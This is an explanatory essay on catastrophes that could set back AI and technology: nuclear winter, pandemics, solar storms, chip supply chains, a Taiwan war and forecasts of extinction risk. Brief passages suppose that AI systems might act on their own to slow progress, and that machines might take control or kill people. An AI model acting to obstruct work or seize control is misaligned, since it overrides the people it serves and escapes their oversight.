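A government that ruled the whole world could impose a lasting halt without anyone's agreement. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that such a government might be far more stable than past dictatorships. Nazi Germany lost a war, and the Soviet Union fell after its later leaders lost faith in the system. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and its subjects would have no freer or richer country to compare with their own. Caplan thought new technology might also solve the problem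 of succession, for example by extending a dictator's life or identifying disloyal candidates. Such a regime could freeze technology without fear of falling behind a rival.

The regime would first have to gain control of every country, which no government has come close to doing, and then keep it. The Soviet Union's 69 years are a poor guide to how long a world government would last, because the Soviet Union had rivals. A better reply is that a dictator has unusually strong reasons to want capable machines. Dictators depend on soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may betray them, and machines that could do those jobs would remove that danger. A dictator might forbid everyone else to do AI research while continuing it in secret.

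## What kinds of catastrophe could set technology back?

Most of the catastrophes people worry about would delay technological progress. A few could reverse it, but only one that killed nearly everyone would clearly end it. The most plausible causes of a reversal are a large nuclear war and an engineered pandemic. AI is easier to interrupt than technology in general, because it depends on chips that very few companies can make. A war over Taiwan could delay AI for years while most of the world still had food, power and hospitals.

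A catastrophe's death toll is a poor guide to its effect on technology. Bostrom calls a recoverable collapse of world civilisation "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". To keep making and improving things, people need food, electricity, factories, knowledge and trading partners, and a disaster can destroy one of these while leaving the others intact.

### People

The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, but it hardly changed what the survivors could make. Most of the dead were farmers, and the surviving farmers still knew how to plough. Random deaths among today's researchers would also slow technological progress rather than reverse it. If a disease killed half of them and changed nothing else, technology would improve half as fast, according to the economists' equation for research.

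A severe pandemic would disrupt much of today's economy, because it depends on small groups of workers who can't be replaced quickly. Electricity grid controllers need long training, and if too many of them stay at home, parts of the grid may have to shut down. Without electricity, water companies can't run their pumps and petrol stations can't fill lorries, so shops run out of food and more workers stay at home to look after their families. Fear could do more damage than illness, because sick workers who recover are back within weeks, while frightened ones may stay at home for as long as the disease is spreading.

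Covid-19 was a weak test of this chain, because it killed roughly one in a hundred of the people it infected, or fewer, and most essential workers kept going to work. In the spring of 2020, some of New York's grid controllers lived at their workplace for weeks to avoid catching it. Technological progress hardly paused. OpenAI published GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in May 2020, and drug companies had vaccines ready before the end of the year. A disease that killed a third of the people it infected might empty the control rooms, and no modern country has faced one.

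Humans have survived every natural disease for some 200,000 years, which suggests that a natural pandemic is unlikely to kill everyone. But that record is weak evidence about engineered diseases. Bostrom worries that biotechnology could combine properties that rarely occur together in nature, such as easy spread and very high lethality. Even then, he thinks some people could survive by isolating themselves in time, though 95% or more of the world's population might die.

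A pandemic like Covid-19 would delay technological progress by months at most, but one that stopped essential work worldwide would reverse it. A pandemic would end progress only if it killed everyone or left too few people to recover. If one killed 95 per cent of today's population, about 400 million people would survive, twice as many as were alive in AD 1. But they would be scattered, and few of them would know how to run a refinery or a chip factory.

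### Food

A nuclear war would kill people by blast, heat and radiation, but the largest estimated death tolls are from hunger. Soot from burning cities could reach the *stratosphere*, the dry layer above the weather, where it would stay for years because no rain would wash it out. It would spread around the world and block sunlight, cooling the ground and causing crops to fail even in countries that no bomb had hit. Researchers call this a *nuclear winter*.

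Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) simulated this chain with models of the climate, crops and fisheries. The table shows four of their scenarios. The last column gives the number of people who would starve by the end of the second year if everyone else received just enough food to live on.

| Weapons exploded | Soot in the stratosphere | Killed directly | Without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
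| 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 million tonnes | 52 million | 926 million |
| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

A 15-kiloton weapon is about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The first three rows describe wars between India and Pakistan, and the last describes a war between Russia and the United States and its allies. In the smallest war, the world's harvest of staple crops falls by about 7% over the first five years. In the largest, it falls by about 90% in the third and fourth years, and farmland is almost 15°C colder at the worst point. During the last ice age, the global average temperature was about 5°C lower than it is now.

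These numbers depend on what people do as well as on the climate. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a review of the research, notes that Xia and colleagues assume that world food trade stops completely and that people adapt little. They leave out greenhouses, hardier crops and foods that grow with little light, such as mushrooms. They also leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would make things worse. In the 47-million-tonne case, there would still be enough food for everyone if people shared it equally, wasted none and ate all the grain they now feed to animals. Most of the 2.5 billion deaths would therefore come from a failure to share and adapt, which is easy to imagine after such a war.

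A team at Penn State University found something similar for maize. According to PreventionWeb, its model shows output falling by 7% after a regional war and by 80% after a global one. This supports the estimates of how crops respond to darkness and cold. It doesn't support the estimates of the soot, because both teams started from the same amounts. (The Penn State figures of 5.5 and 165 million American tons are 5 and 150 million tonnes.)

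#### How much soot would rise?

The soot is the most disputed part of the chain. Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, simulated the smallest of these wars at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. When they put 5 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere, they got about as much cooling as earlier researchers had. But when they simulated the fires too, the cities produced about 3.7 million tonnes, and nearly all of it stayed below about 12 km, where rain and snow soon remove it, and none of these simulations led to a nuclear winter.

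The two sides largely agree about what soot in the stratosphere would do. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces their disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire they expect in a bombed city. In a *firestorm*, many fires merge into one, which sucks in air from all sides and lifts smoke very high. The bomb at Hiroshima caused a firestorm, but the more powerful one at Nagasaki didn't, partly because hills divided the city and there was less to burn.

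*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) found that whether such a war would cool the world depends on how much fuel burns. If 10 kg burns per square metre of city, weather soon removes the soot and the world doesn't cool. If 160 kg burns per square metre, in a hundred firestorms at once, soot reaches the stratosphere and blocks sunlight for about four years. In earlier simulations, this lasted 8 to 15 years.

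Moisture also affects how high smoke rises, because water vapour in the column condenses and gives off heat, which pushes the column higher. *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere* (2022) calculates that to reach the stratosphere, a dry column would have to be at least 60°C warmer than its surroundings about a kilometre up, and that dry firestorms reach at most half of that. Columns in moist air do reach the stratosphere. This weakens any reassuring result from a model that left out moisture.

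More recently, researchers at Exeter simulated a small nuclear war at the border between Ukraine and Russia. In the simulation, the Northern Hemisphere cooled by an average of about 1°C in the first year, with drops of about 5°C in Russia and 4°C in the United States. The effects lasted about six years, according to the University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*. Like the other estimates, this one depends on assumptions about how much soot rises and how far.

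*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review by the National Academies requested by the US Congress, sets out four plausible wars, with 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one. It contains no new simulations, leaves out radioactive fallout and gives no death tolls. Its main finding is that uncertainty builds up at every step from the first explosion to the effects on society. Scientists understand the climate fairly well, but know much less about how modern cities burn, and least about how governments and markets would behave. The National Academies also found that many older studies assumed far more warheads than countries now have, and that a country would probably use about half of its stock. Xia and colleagues' largest war has more than twice as many explosions as the largest of these four.

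This uncertainty is greatest for small wars. Reisner and colleagues' result for a hundred small bombs doesn't show that thousands of larger ones would be harmless. A regional war would devastate the countries that fought it, but would probably only delay progress in the world's best technology. A war between great powers would reverse that progress even if little soot rose, because of the damage to industry.

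A nuclear war would set AI progress back more than the death toll suggests. Nearly all the leading AI laboratories and advanced chip factories are in the Northern Hemisphere, where the National Academies place all their war scenarios. Australia has the best food supply after the worst war in Xia and colleagues' study, thanks to its wheat, but it has no factory that can make advanced chips.

#### Eruptions and impacts

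Large volcanic eruptions also dim the sun, with droplets of sulphuric acid instead of soot. Most of the droplets fall out of the air within two or three years. Tambora, in Indonesia, threw out more than 100 cubic kilometres of rock and ash in 1815. The next year, New England had summer frosts and parts of Europe had famine, but the Industrial Revolution continued. Eruptions of that size happen once or twice in a thousand years.

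A *supereruption* is about ten times as large as Tambora's, and geologists typically estimate that one happens once in some tens of thousands of years. Toba, also in Indonesia, erupted on this scale about 74,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found sites in southern Africa where people seem to have lived through it without much trouble, though some scientists used to think it had nearly wiped out humanity. But those people hunted and gathered over wide areas. Today's eight billion people, with three or four months' supply of grain in store, are much more exposed to two bad harvests in a row. Another Tambora would delay technological progress, while a supereruption could cause enough famine and conflict to reverse it.

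A large asteroid would do most of its worldwide damage by filling the air with dust and soot. One about a kilometre wide hits the Earth roughly every half a million years and could ruin harvests everywhere. The one that killed off the dinosaurs 66 million years ago was about ten kilometres wide, and an impact on that scale might end technological progress by killing everyone. Asteroid impacts are the best understood of the catastrophes in this section. Astronomers have found nearly all the nearby asteroids wider than a kilometre and know of none that will hit the Earth in the next century. In 2022, NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it, so people may be able to prevent some impacts. A comet from the outer solar system would give much less warning.

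#### Climate change

Climate change also threatens harvests, but over decades, which gives farmers time to switch crops and cities time to build defences. Most economic assessments therefore project that it will slow growth. Bostrom cites the Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government, which estimated that unchecked warming would do as much harm as permanently cutting consumption per person by 5 to 20%. If the economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year, a loss of 20% sets it back by about 11 years. Bostrom concludes that other influences on growth this century will completely outweigh the warming.

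He assumes that growth will continue, which is part of what anyone arguing from the long trend has to show. Some economists also think the standard estimates of climate damage are much too low. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated in 2024 that each extra degree of warming lowers world output by about 12%. At that rate, three degrees would lower output by about a third, or some 20 years of growth. Even such a terrible loss of income would only delay technological progress.

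*Climate Endgame* (2022), by Luke Kemp and colleagues, argues that researchers have neglected warming of 3°C or more, and that the danger lies less in a steady loss of income than in several failures at once. For example, harvests might fail in several exporting countries in the same year, while people were already fleeing heat and floods. If this led to a war between nuclear powers, the war would do most of the damage to technology, but climate change would have helped to cause it. On this view, climate change makes other catastrophes more likely and harder to recover from. Nobody has shown that climate change alone could reverse technological progress, though few researchers have looked closely at the worst cases.

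### Power and industry

A nuclear war would also destroy industry directly. Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger (2024), in *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War*, argue that a war between major powers could bring down industry across much of the world by breaking its supply chains. An undamaged factory in Brazil would still stop if its spare parts came from Germany. Trade ties economies together much more closely now than it did during the Cold War. NTI (2025), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, counts nearly 400 trade agreements in the 2020s, compared with about 50 in the 1950s.

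The loss of industry would then reduce the food supply further. About half of the world's people eat food grown with artificial nitrogen fertiliser, which factories make mainly from natural gas. Even if Reisner and colleagues are right about the soot, a country that had imported its fertiliser, pesticides and diesel would harvest much less if those imports stopped.

A solar storm could disable power grids without killing anyone directly. The sun sometimes throws out a huge cloud of magnetised gas. If the cloud hits the Earth, it disturbs the planet's magnetic field, and the changing field drives electric currents through long power lines. These currents change slowly, unlike the grid's normal alternating current, and can overload the iron cores of large transformers. The transformers may overheat, or safety equipment may shut the lines down first.

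In March 1989, a geomagnetic storm knocked out Quebec's power grid within two minutes, leaving about six million people without electricity for some nine hours. The Carrington event, a storm in 1859, was probably much stronger. It gave telegraph operators electric shocks but caused no blackouts because power grids didn't exist yet.

Experts disagree about how long a repeat of the 1859 solar storm would keep the power off. In 2012, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, concluded that the most likely result was a voltage collapse, which would shut grids down before many transformers burned out. Engineers could then restart them within hours or days. A year later, the insurance market Lloyd's estimated that 20 to 40 million Americans could lose power for 16 days to two years. The two estimates differ mainly over how many large transformers would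 be destroyed. Manufacturers build these to order, which often takes two years or more, and few companies keep many spares.

Even a short power cut can interrupt chipmaking for a long time. When a winter storm cut the electricity in Texas in February 2021, Samsung's factory in Austin took more than a month to return to normal production. A solar storm would most likely cause a delay of days, but if it burned out transformers on several continents at once, the factories that make replacements might have no power either, and technological progress could reverse. A nuclear weapon exploded high above the atmosphere or a well-planned cyberattack could also damage grids, and the attacker could strike again.

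### Knowledge

No likely disaster would destroy written knowledge everywhere, because copies exist in too many places. A fire or cyberattack at one leading AI company would probably set progress back by a year or two at most. These companies keep their best models to themselves, but people all over the world have downloaded the files that make up slightly older ones.

Copies protect knowledge only if they don't all fail together. In 2017, malicious software wiped the computers of the shipping company Maersk, including nearly all its copies of the directory that controlled access to its network. The copies updated one another automatically, so the company hadn't planned for losing them all at once. Its engineers found one intact copy in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the machine before the attack.

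Unwritten skills are easier to lose. American engineers once made a secret material for nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank, and then closed the plant. When they needed more of it in the 2000s, most of the people who had made it were gone, and their successors struggled for years to reproduce it. They eventually discovered that it depended on an impurity that the old process had introduced by accident and nobody had recorded. These engineers had money, electricity and most of the original records, while survivors of a nuclear war trying to restart a chip factory would have less of all three. Losing knowledge would by itself delay progress rather than reverse it, but it would make a reversal from another cause deeper.

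### Trade and the supply of chips

AI could stop improving quickly after a much smaller disaster than any collapse, because making an advanced chip takes companies in several countries, some of which have no substitute. An AI processor from the American company Nvidia goes through roughly these steps:

1. Nvidia's engineers design the chip with software that comes almost entirely from three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens.
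2. Other companies grow silicon crystals and slice them into wafers. Two Japanese firms, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, make about half of the world's supply. They melt the silicon in containers of extremely pure quartz, most of which comes from mines near Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina.
3. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, prints billions of transistors on each wafer. It needs light-sensitive coatings, which come mostly from Japan, and printing machines that only one company in the world sells, ASML in the Netherlands. Those machines in turn need mirrors that only the German company Zeiss makes.
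4. TSMC joins the finished processor to fast memory chips from one of three suppliers, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea or Micron in the United States.

The danger grows with the number of suppliers that nobody can replace. If a chip needs 20 of them, and each has a 95% chance of getting through a crisis, the chance that all of them do is only about 36%. Stockpiles can cover a short gap. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene closed the quartz mines at Spruce Pine for some weeks, and chipmakers used their stored quartz. Losing ASML's factory or most of TSMC's would disrupt supply for far longer than any stockpile could last.

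#### What a war over Taiwan would remove

Bloomberg Economics (2026) modelled a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that draws in the United States. It doesn't consider such a war imminent but thinks the risk is rising. Losing Taiwan's factories would remove 62% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced *logic chips*, which process information, and 31% of its capacity to make less advanced ones. Combined with sanctions, blocked shipping and missing materials, this loss would cut production of advanced electronics outside China by 75%.

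World output would be 9.6% lower in the first year. That loss, about $10.6 trillion, would be larger than in the 2008 financial crisis or the Covid-19 pandemic. Taiwan's economy would shrink by 40%, South Korea's by 23% and America's by 6.6%. These figures assume that output in every industry that uses chips falls in line with the chip supply. If those industries stopped completely, the loss would exceed 15%, though stockpiles could reduce the damage.

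China could also blockade Taiwan without invading. Bloomberg Economics estimates that this would cut production of advanced electronics by 60%. Vision of Humanity estimates that a blockade would cost the world $2.7 trillion, or 2.8% of output in the first year. Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated earlier that companies that use Taiwanese chips might lose $1.6 trillion in yearly revenue, but lost revenue isn't comparable with the other figures.

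Estimates of Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips also differ. Rhodium Group puts it at 92% for chips with features smaller than 10 nanometres, while Bloomberg Economics puts it at 62%, based on capacity in 2024. The sources may define "most advanced" differently, and companies have been building factories elsewhere. The higher figure may be closer to the truth for AI, because TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's best processors, and even those it makes in Arizona have mostly gone to Taiwan for final assembly.

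Bloomberg Economics thinks the fighting might last a few months, though it counts the losses over a year. The chip shortage could last much longer. Many military targets are close to the chip factories, so bombs could hit the factories by accident, and engineers might refuse to work in a city under siege. TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached full-scale production there in late 2024, with help from experienced staff and suppliers in Taiwan. Replacing most of the island's capacity without that help would probably take longer.

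To estimate what that would mean for AI, suppose the number of AI chips in use doubles every year, so that each year's production equals the number already running. If a war removed 92% of production and replacing it took four years, the world would end those years with about 1.3 times as many chips as it started with, instead of 16 times as many. If the doubling then resumed, AI would be about three and a half years behind where it would have been. This slightly overstates the delay, because researchers would keep finding more efficient ways to use the existing chips.

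In a war over Taiwan, a shortage of money might be a bigger problem for AI companies than a shortage of chips. The largest American technology companies make up more than 30% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of leading American shares, and investors value them partly on their hopes for AI. Bloomberg Economics warns that a crisis could cause a worse crash than its model shows. AI companies that depend on investors for cash might then be unable to buy whatever chips were still on sale. But governments at war spend heavily on technology they think will help them win, as they did on radar, jet engines and early computers in the 1940s. The war could therefore leave less money for chatbots and more for military AI.

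The result would be a delay of several years. But Bloomberg Economics' scenario excludes nuclear weapons and attacks on the American or Chinese mainland. A war that escalated that far would do much more damage than the loss of the chip factories.

### Disasters caused with the help of AI

AI could contribute to several of these catastrophes. Terrorists might use it to design a disease, hackers might use it to shut down a power grid, or a faulty AI warning system might lead a government to believe that enemy missiles were on their way. Such disasters would harm technology as much as if AI had not been involved, so they belong with the pandemics, blackouts and wars above. A smaller AI accident could also frighten governments into banning further work, which would delay AI for as long as the ban held.

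Unlike other catastrophes, a takeover by machines might prove the argument from the long trend right. If machines took control because they had surpassed humans at everything that matters, the argument's conclusion would be true, however bad the result was for people. Bostrom counts superintelligent machines among the most serious dangers of this century because their actions could determine whether humanity has a future. Fearing this outcome gives us no reason to think the conclusion false, so some dangers from AI should not be counted as possible setbacks.

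Machines might also become able to kill or overpower people before they can do everything that people do. They might be excellent at hacking and designing weapons but unable to mend a power line or run a quartz mine. If such machines killed everyone, the power stations would soon stop, and nobody would be left to make new chips. Technological progress would then end for good, before machines had surpassed humans at everything. Butler noticed in 1863 that machines could not last without people to maintain them, and this is still true of an AI system that depends on Spruce Pine, ASML and TSMC.

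## How likely is a setback before machines surpass humans?

By most published estimates, humans are unlikely to go extinct before machines surpass them, unless machines take many centuries to do so. A setback that only delays AI by several years is far more likely. The most detailed estimate puts the combined chance that war, pandemic or economic depression delays AI past 2043 at about 40%. Estimates for natural disasters are more reliable than those for wars, engineered diseases and AI, because they are based on a long record rather than mostly on forecasters' judgment.

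### Natural extinction

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) calculates how high the natural risk of extinction could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of extinction per year is a constant *r*, the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*^(−*rt*). If *r* were 1 in 14,000 (about 0.7% a century), the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be about one in a million, so the paper treats a risk that high as almost impossible. If *r* were 1 in 87,000 (about 0.1% a century), the chance would be one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the second limit falls to about 0.01% a century.

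The method covers dangers that nobody has thought of, because it doesn't require a list of them. Its result is also consistent with the fossil record of other species. The highest extinction rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for typical mammals works out at about 1 in 560,000 a year, and *Homo erectus* lasted 1.7 million years.

A low risk of extinction doesn't imply a low risk of setbacks. Disasters that killed half of all people could have happened several times in 200,000 years without ending the species. The calculation also doesn't cover new dangers. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. By his estimate, even if only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year would have been more than four times the highest limit on natural extinction risk.

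### The anthropic shadow

In a 2010 paper, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used the term "anthropic shadow" for the survivorship bias that can make survivors' past look safer than it was.

Imagine 100 planets like ours. On each, some disaster had a 50% chance of striking in the last 100,000 years. The disaster kills everyone nine times out of ten. It struck 50 planets and left survivors on five, so 55 planets still have inhabitants. Only five of those 55, or 9%, have the disaster in their past. Inhabitants who compared histories would conclude that the risk was 9% when it was 50%.

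Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their own limits. In their simplest model, a chance event, such as a mutation that makes language possible, gives a species the ability to study its history. Even if that event would normally take far longer than 200,000 years, the limits less than double. This is because if extinction usually came within 1,000 years, the few species that survived to develop science would have done so within about 1,000 years, and would look back on a much shorter history than ours.

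The argument fails if science always takes about 200,000 years to develop, because then every scientist sees a long history whatever the risk was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. If the risk were 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years would be about one in 500 million (they give one in 200 million). Anyone who accepts that humans were that lucky should also accept that some might have developed science early. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

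Some philosophers, including Teruji Thomas, deny that there is any bias to correct. Suppose the example also includes 100 safe planets, where the disaster never happens. People with a clean history then live on 100 safe planets and 50 dangerous ones, so they should think their planet is twice as likely to be safe as dangerous, which is what they would conclude if they ignored the shadow. The opposing view is that people should take their own existence for granted and compare only what the inhabitants of each kind of planet see. Everyone on the safe planets sees a clean history, but so do 91% of people on the dangerous ones, so a clean history is almost no evidence that a planet is safe. The disagreement is about whether a person's own existence counts as evidence, which philosophers haven't settled.

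The dispute matters much less for smaller catastrophes. A nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions of people to record it, so the absence of such a war since 1945 is evidence about how likely one is, though it covers only 81 years.

### What forecasters believe

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes more than extinction. A comparison by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute lists his estimates for individual causes: 10% for AI, about 3% for engineered diseases, 0.1% for nuclear war and 0.01% for natural diseases.

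More than half of Ord's total comes from AI, and much of that might not count as a setback, because the machines might already have surpassed humans. Without AI, and treating the other risks as independent, his total is about 7%.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people between June and October 2022. About half were superforecasters, and most of the others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or existential risk in general. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their numbers over four stages. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay a prize, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the others would forecast.

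A "catastrophe" in the tournament meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000. These are the median forecasts for 2100:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.4% | 3% |
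| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% |

Both groups thought extinction much less likely than catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species* explains that a disaster would have to eliminate virtually everyone, in all the environments where people live. Superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, about 50 times the chance they gave it of causing extinction.

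The two groups disagreed most about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although participants could earn money by being persuasive. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested reasons to doubt both groups. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes these risks very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, so those who stayed may have been unusual.

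In a separate survey of the public, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when researchers asked for odds (such as "1 in 1,000") instead of percentages. A member of the institute's staff thought that experts and superforecasters would be less sensitive to the wording, but nobody had tested this. Forecasts of 0.4% and 3% may therefore differ partly because people have little practice with small probabilities.

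By mid-2025, the organisers could check 38 of the shorter-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters especially, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. That is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' low figures for AI, but it doesn't show that their figures for war or disease are too low. Faster progress in AI would also leave less time for a war or a disease to cause a setback before machines surpass humans.

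### The chance of a delay

All these forecasts leave out smaller setbacks, such as a war over Taiwan that kills far less than a tenth of humanity but stops most of the world's production of AI chips. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is the fullest attempt to include them. It uses a demanding standard, AI that can do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour, and lists ten things that must all happen by 2043 to meet it. Five are technical, and the other five require that progress not be "derailed", meaning delayed past 2043.

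| Cause of delay | Chance of avoiding it by 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 70% | 90% |
| Caution by or about advanced AI | 90% | 95% |
| War | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemic | 90% | 95% |
| Depression | 95% | 98% |
| All five | 38% | 72% |

The chance of avoiding just the last three is about 60% by 2043 and 84% by 2100. The figures for 2100 are higher, despite the extra time for things to go wrong, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reason that a war or depression could stop AI research for decades and still leave enough time to finish the work. Their 38% is therefore the chance of meeting a deadline without a serious delay, and the other 62% covers any such delay, not just a collapse.

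Their reasons differ from cause to cause:

- **Regulation:** As machines learn to think and talk and their prices fall, people will fear for their jobs and governments for their security. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect governments to act, though probably not to stop the technology.
- **Caution about AI:** Early machines that are intelligent but expensive might advise people to slow down, or act to slow progress themselves.
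- **War:** Six superforecasters had given a median 14% chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan with at least 100 deaths within five years, which comes to 36% over 15 years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders settle on a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 and a 75% chance that such a war would push AI past the deadline, which multiply to 30%.
- **Pandemic:** They give natural and engineered diseases a 5% chance each of causing a long enough delay. They estimate an 18% chance of another pandemic like that of 1918 within 20 years, but expect better medicine to limit the damage.
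- **Depression:** They count one depression in 200 years that slowed technology, which suggests a 10% chance in 20 years, and assume that half of such depressions would delay AI enough to matter. American patent applications fell by over 40% in the Great Depression and didn't recover until the 1960s.

#### Dependence and conditioning

Multiplying the five figures is correct only if each is the chance of avoiding one cause given that the world avoids the others. A pandemic might cause a depression, for example, and a depression might cause a war. If the five figures were estimated separately, without that assumption, and the disasters tend to occur together, the chance of avoiding them all is higher than 38%, but no higher than 70%, the lowest single figure. For war, pandemic and depression alone, the chance ranges from 60% if they are independent to 70% if the smaller risks occur only alongside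 war.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that their figures are conditional, which would make the multiplication valid. But critics doubt that they imagined the conditions fully. The figure for war is supposed to assume that people have already built enormous numbers of chips and power stations. In such a world, much less might depend on Taiwan, in which case a 30% chance of a delay from war would be too high. Sanders conceded in an online discussion that they may have relied too much on where factories are today. Similarly, strict regulation would slow research and chip production, so a world on course to complete the technical steps would probably have less regulation.

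In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver made this kind of mistake when he gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He divided the contest into six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance at each, but a candidate who had passed five stages would have had much better than even odds at the sixth.

Another objection is that the list includes surprises that would delay AI but none that might speed it up, such as an arms race, an investment boom, or a scientific breakthrough by an early machine. A critic calculated that if each of these had a 5% chance of bringing AI before 2043, the overall estimate would rise from 0.4% to about 14%. This hardly affects the odds of a delay, but it means the 0.4% estimate could be far too low.

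#### What later progress has tested

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the five technical steps a combined probability of only about 1%, which accounts for most of their pessimism. Progress since 2023 has partly tested three of the steps.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 16% chance that running such an AI would cost less than $25 an hour. They started from the brain, which they thought performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, and allowed for AI that needs up to 10,000 times more or less. GPT-6 Astra has since solved two open Erdős problems on a budget of $300 each. Each budget would rent an H100 chip for 120 hours at $2.50 an hour, a typical price in 2025. At 10^15 operations a second, the chip would perform about 4 × 10^20 operations in that time, roughly what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think a brain performs in one second. Even counting its 66 failures, Astra would have used only as many operations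 as they think a brain performs in minutes. This rough comparison leaves out training, but it suggests that some difficult mental work needs far less computing than their starting point implies.

They gave only a 40% chance that machines would learn faster than people, because many skills require slow feedback from the real world. In the small game worlds of ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed about half as many actions per level as human players. That is evidence against their view in simple, closed worlds, but it doesn't show that machines would learn faster at skills such as running a company, where feedback can take years.

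For chips, they doubted that Nvidia's data-centre revenue would keep growing at about 50% a year, a rate they called "blistering". Revenue was $15 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023. At that rate it would have reached $34 billion two years later, but it reached about $115 billion. Some of the increase came from higher prices, and two years of growth can't show what will happen over twenty.

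Nothing comparable has happened with their requirement for cheap, capable robots, so their 60% for that step is still largely untested.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected that if AI met their standard by 2043, it would do so near the end of the period. They advised anyone who expects it within five or ten years to assume a substantially lower chance of delay. If the 40% chance of a delay from war, pandemic or depression is spread evenly over 20 years, it falls to about 23% for ten years and 12% for five.

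### Which comes first?

The chance of a setback therefore depends on how long machines take to surpass humans. Let λ be the yearly chance of a setback and μ the yearly chance that machines surpass humans, and suppose that both stay constant. In any short period, the chances of the two events are in the ratio λ to μ. When one of them finally happens, the chance that it is the setback is

λ/(λ + μ).

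If λ is 0.2% and μ is 5%, the setback comes first about 4% of the time. If μ is only 0.5%, it comes first about 29% of the time.

The table applies this to the estimates above. The first four rows spread the tournament's forecasts evenly over the 78 years to 2100, and the last spreads Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures evenly over 20 years.

| Setback and source of the estimate | λ per year | First if μ = 5% | First if μ = 1% | First if μ = 0.5% |
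|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.013% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction, experts | 0.08% | 2% | 7% | 14% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.12% | 2% | 11% | 19% |
| Catastrophe, experts | 0.29% | 5% | 22% | 37% |
| Delay from war, pandemic or depression, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 2.6% | 34% | 72% | 84% |

The figures in the first four rows are probably a little too high, because they include disasters that machines might cause after surpassing humans. The figure in the last row is less reliable than the others, because a delay long enough to miss a deadline in 2043 might not matter if machines would otherwise have surpassed humans in 2030.

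Assuming constant rates is unrealistic, because machines can't surpass humans until researchers have solved the remaining problems, but it makes little difference here. If machines were certain to surpass humans in exactly 20 years, a λ of 0.2% would give a 4% chance of a setback first, the same as with a μ of 5%. If it took exactly 200 years, the chance would be 33%, compared with 29% under a constant rate.

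The definition of "surpass" matters much more. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, machines had even odds of surpassing humans at every task by 2042 and in every occupation by 2098. These dates correspond to a μ of about 4% and 1%. With λ at 0.2%, the chance that a setback comes first is about 5% for tasks and 18% for occupations.

#### If AI raises the risk

So far λ and μ have been independent, so faster progress in AI always makes a setback less likely to come first. That may not hold if AI itself raises λ. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think it would, because a country that saw a rival about to build machines that surpass humans might attack before the rival succeeded.

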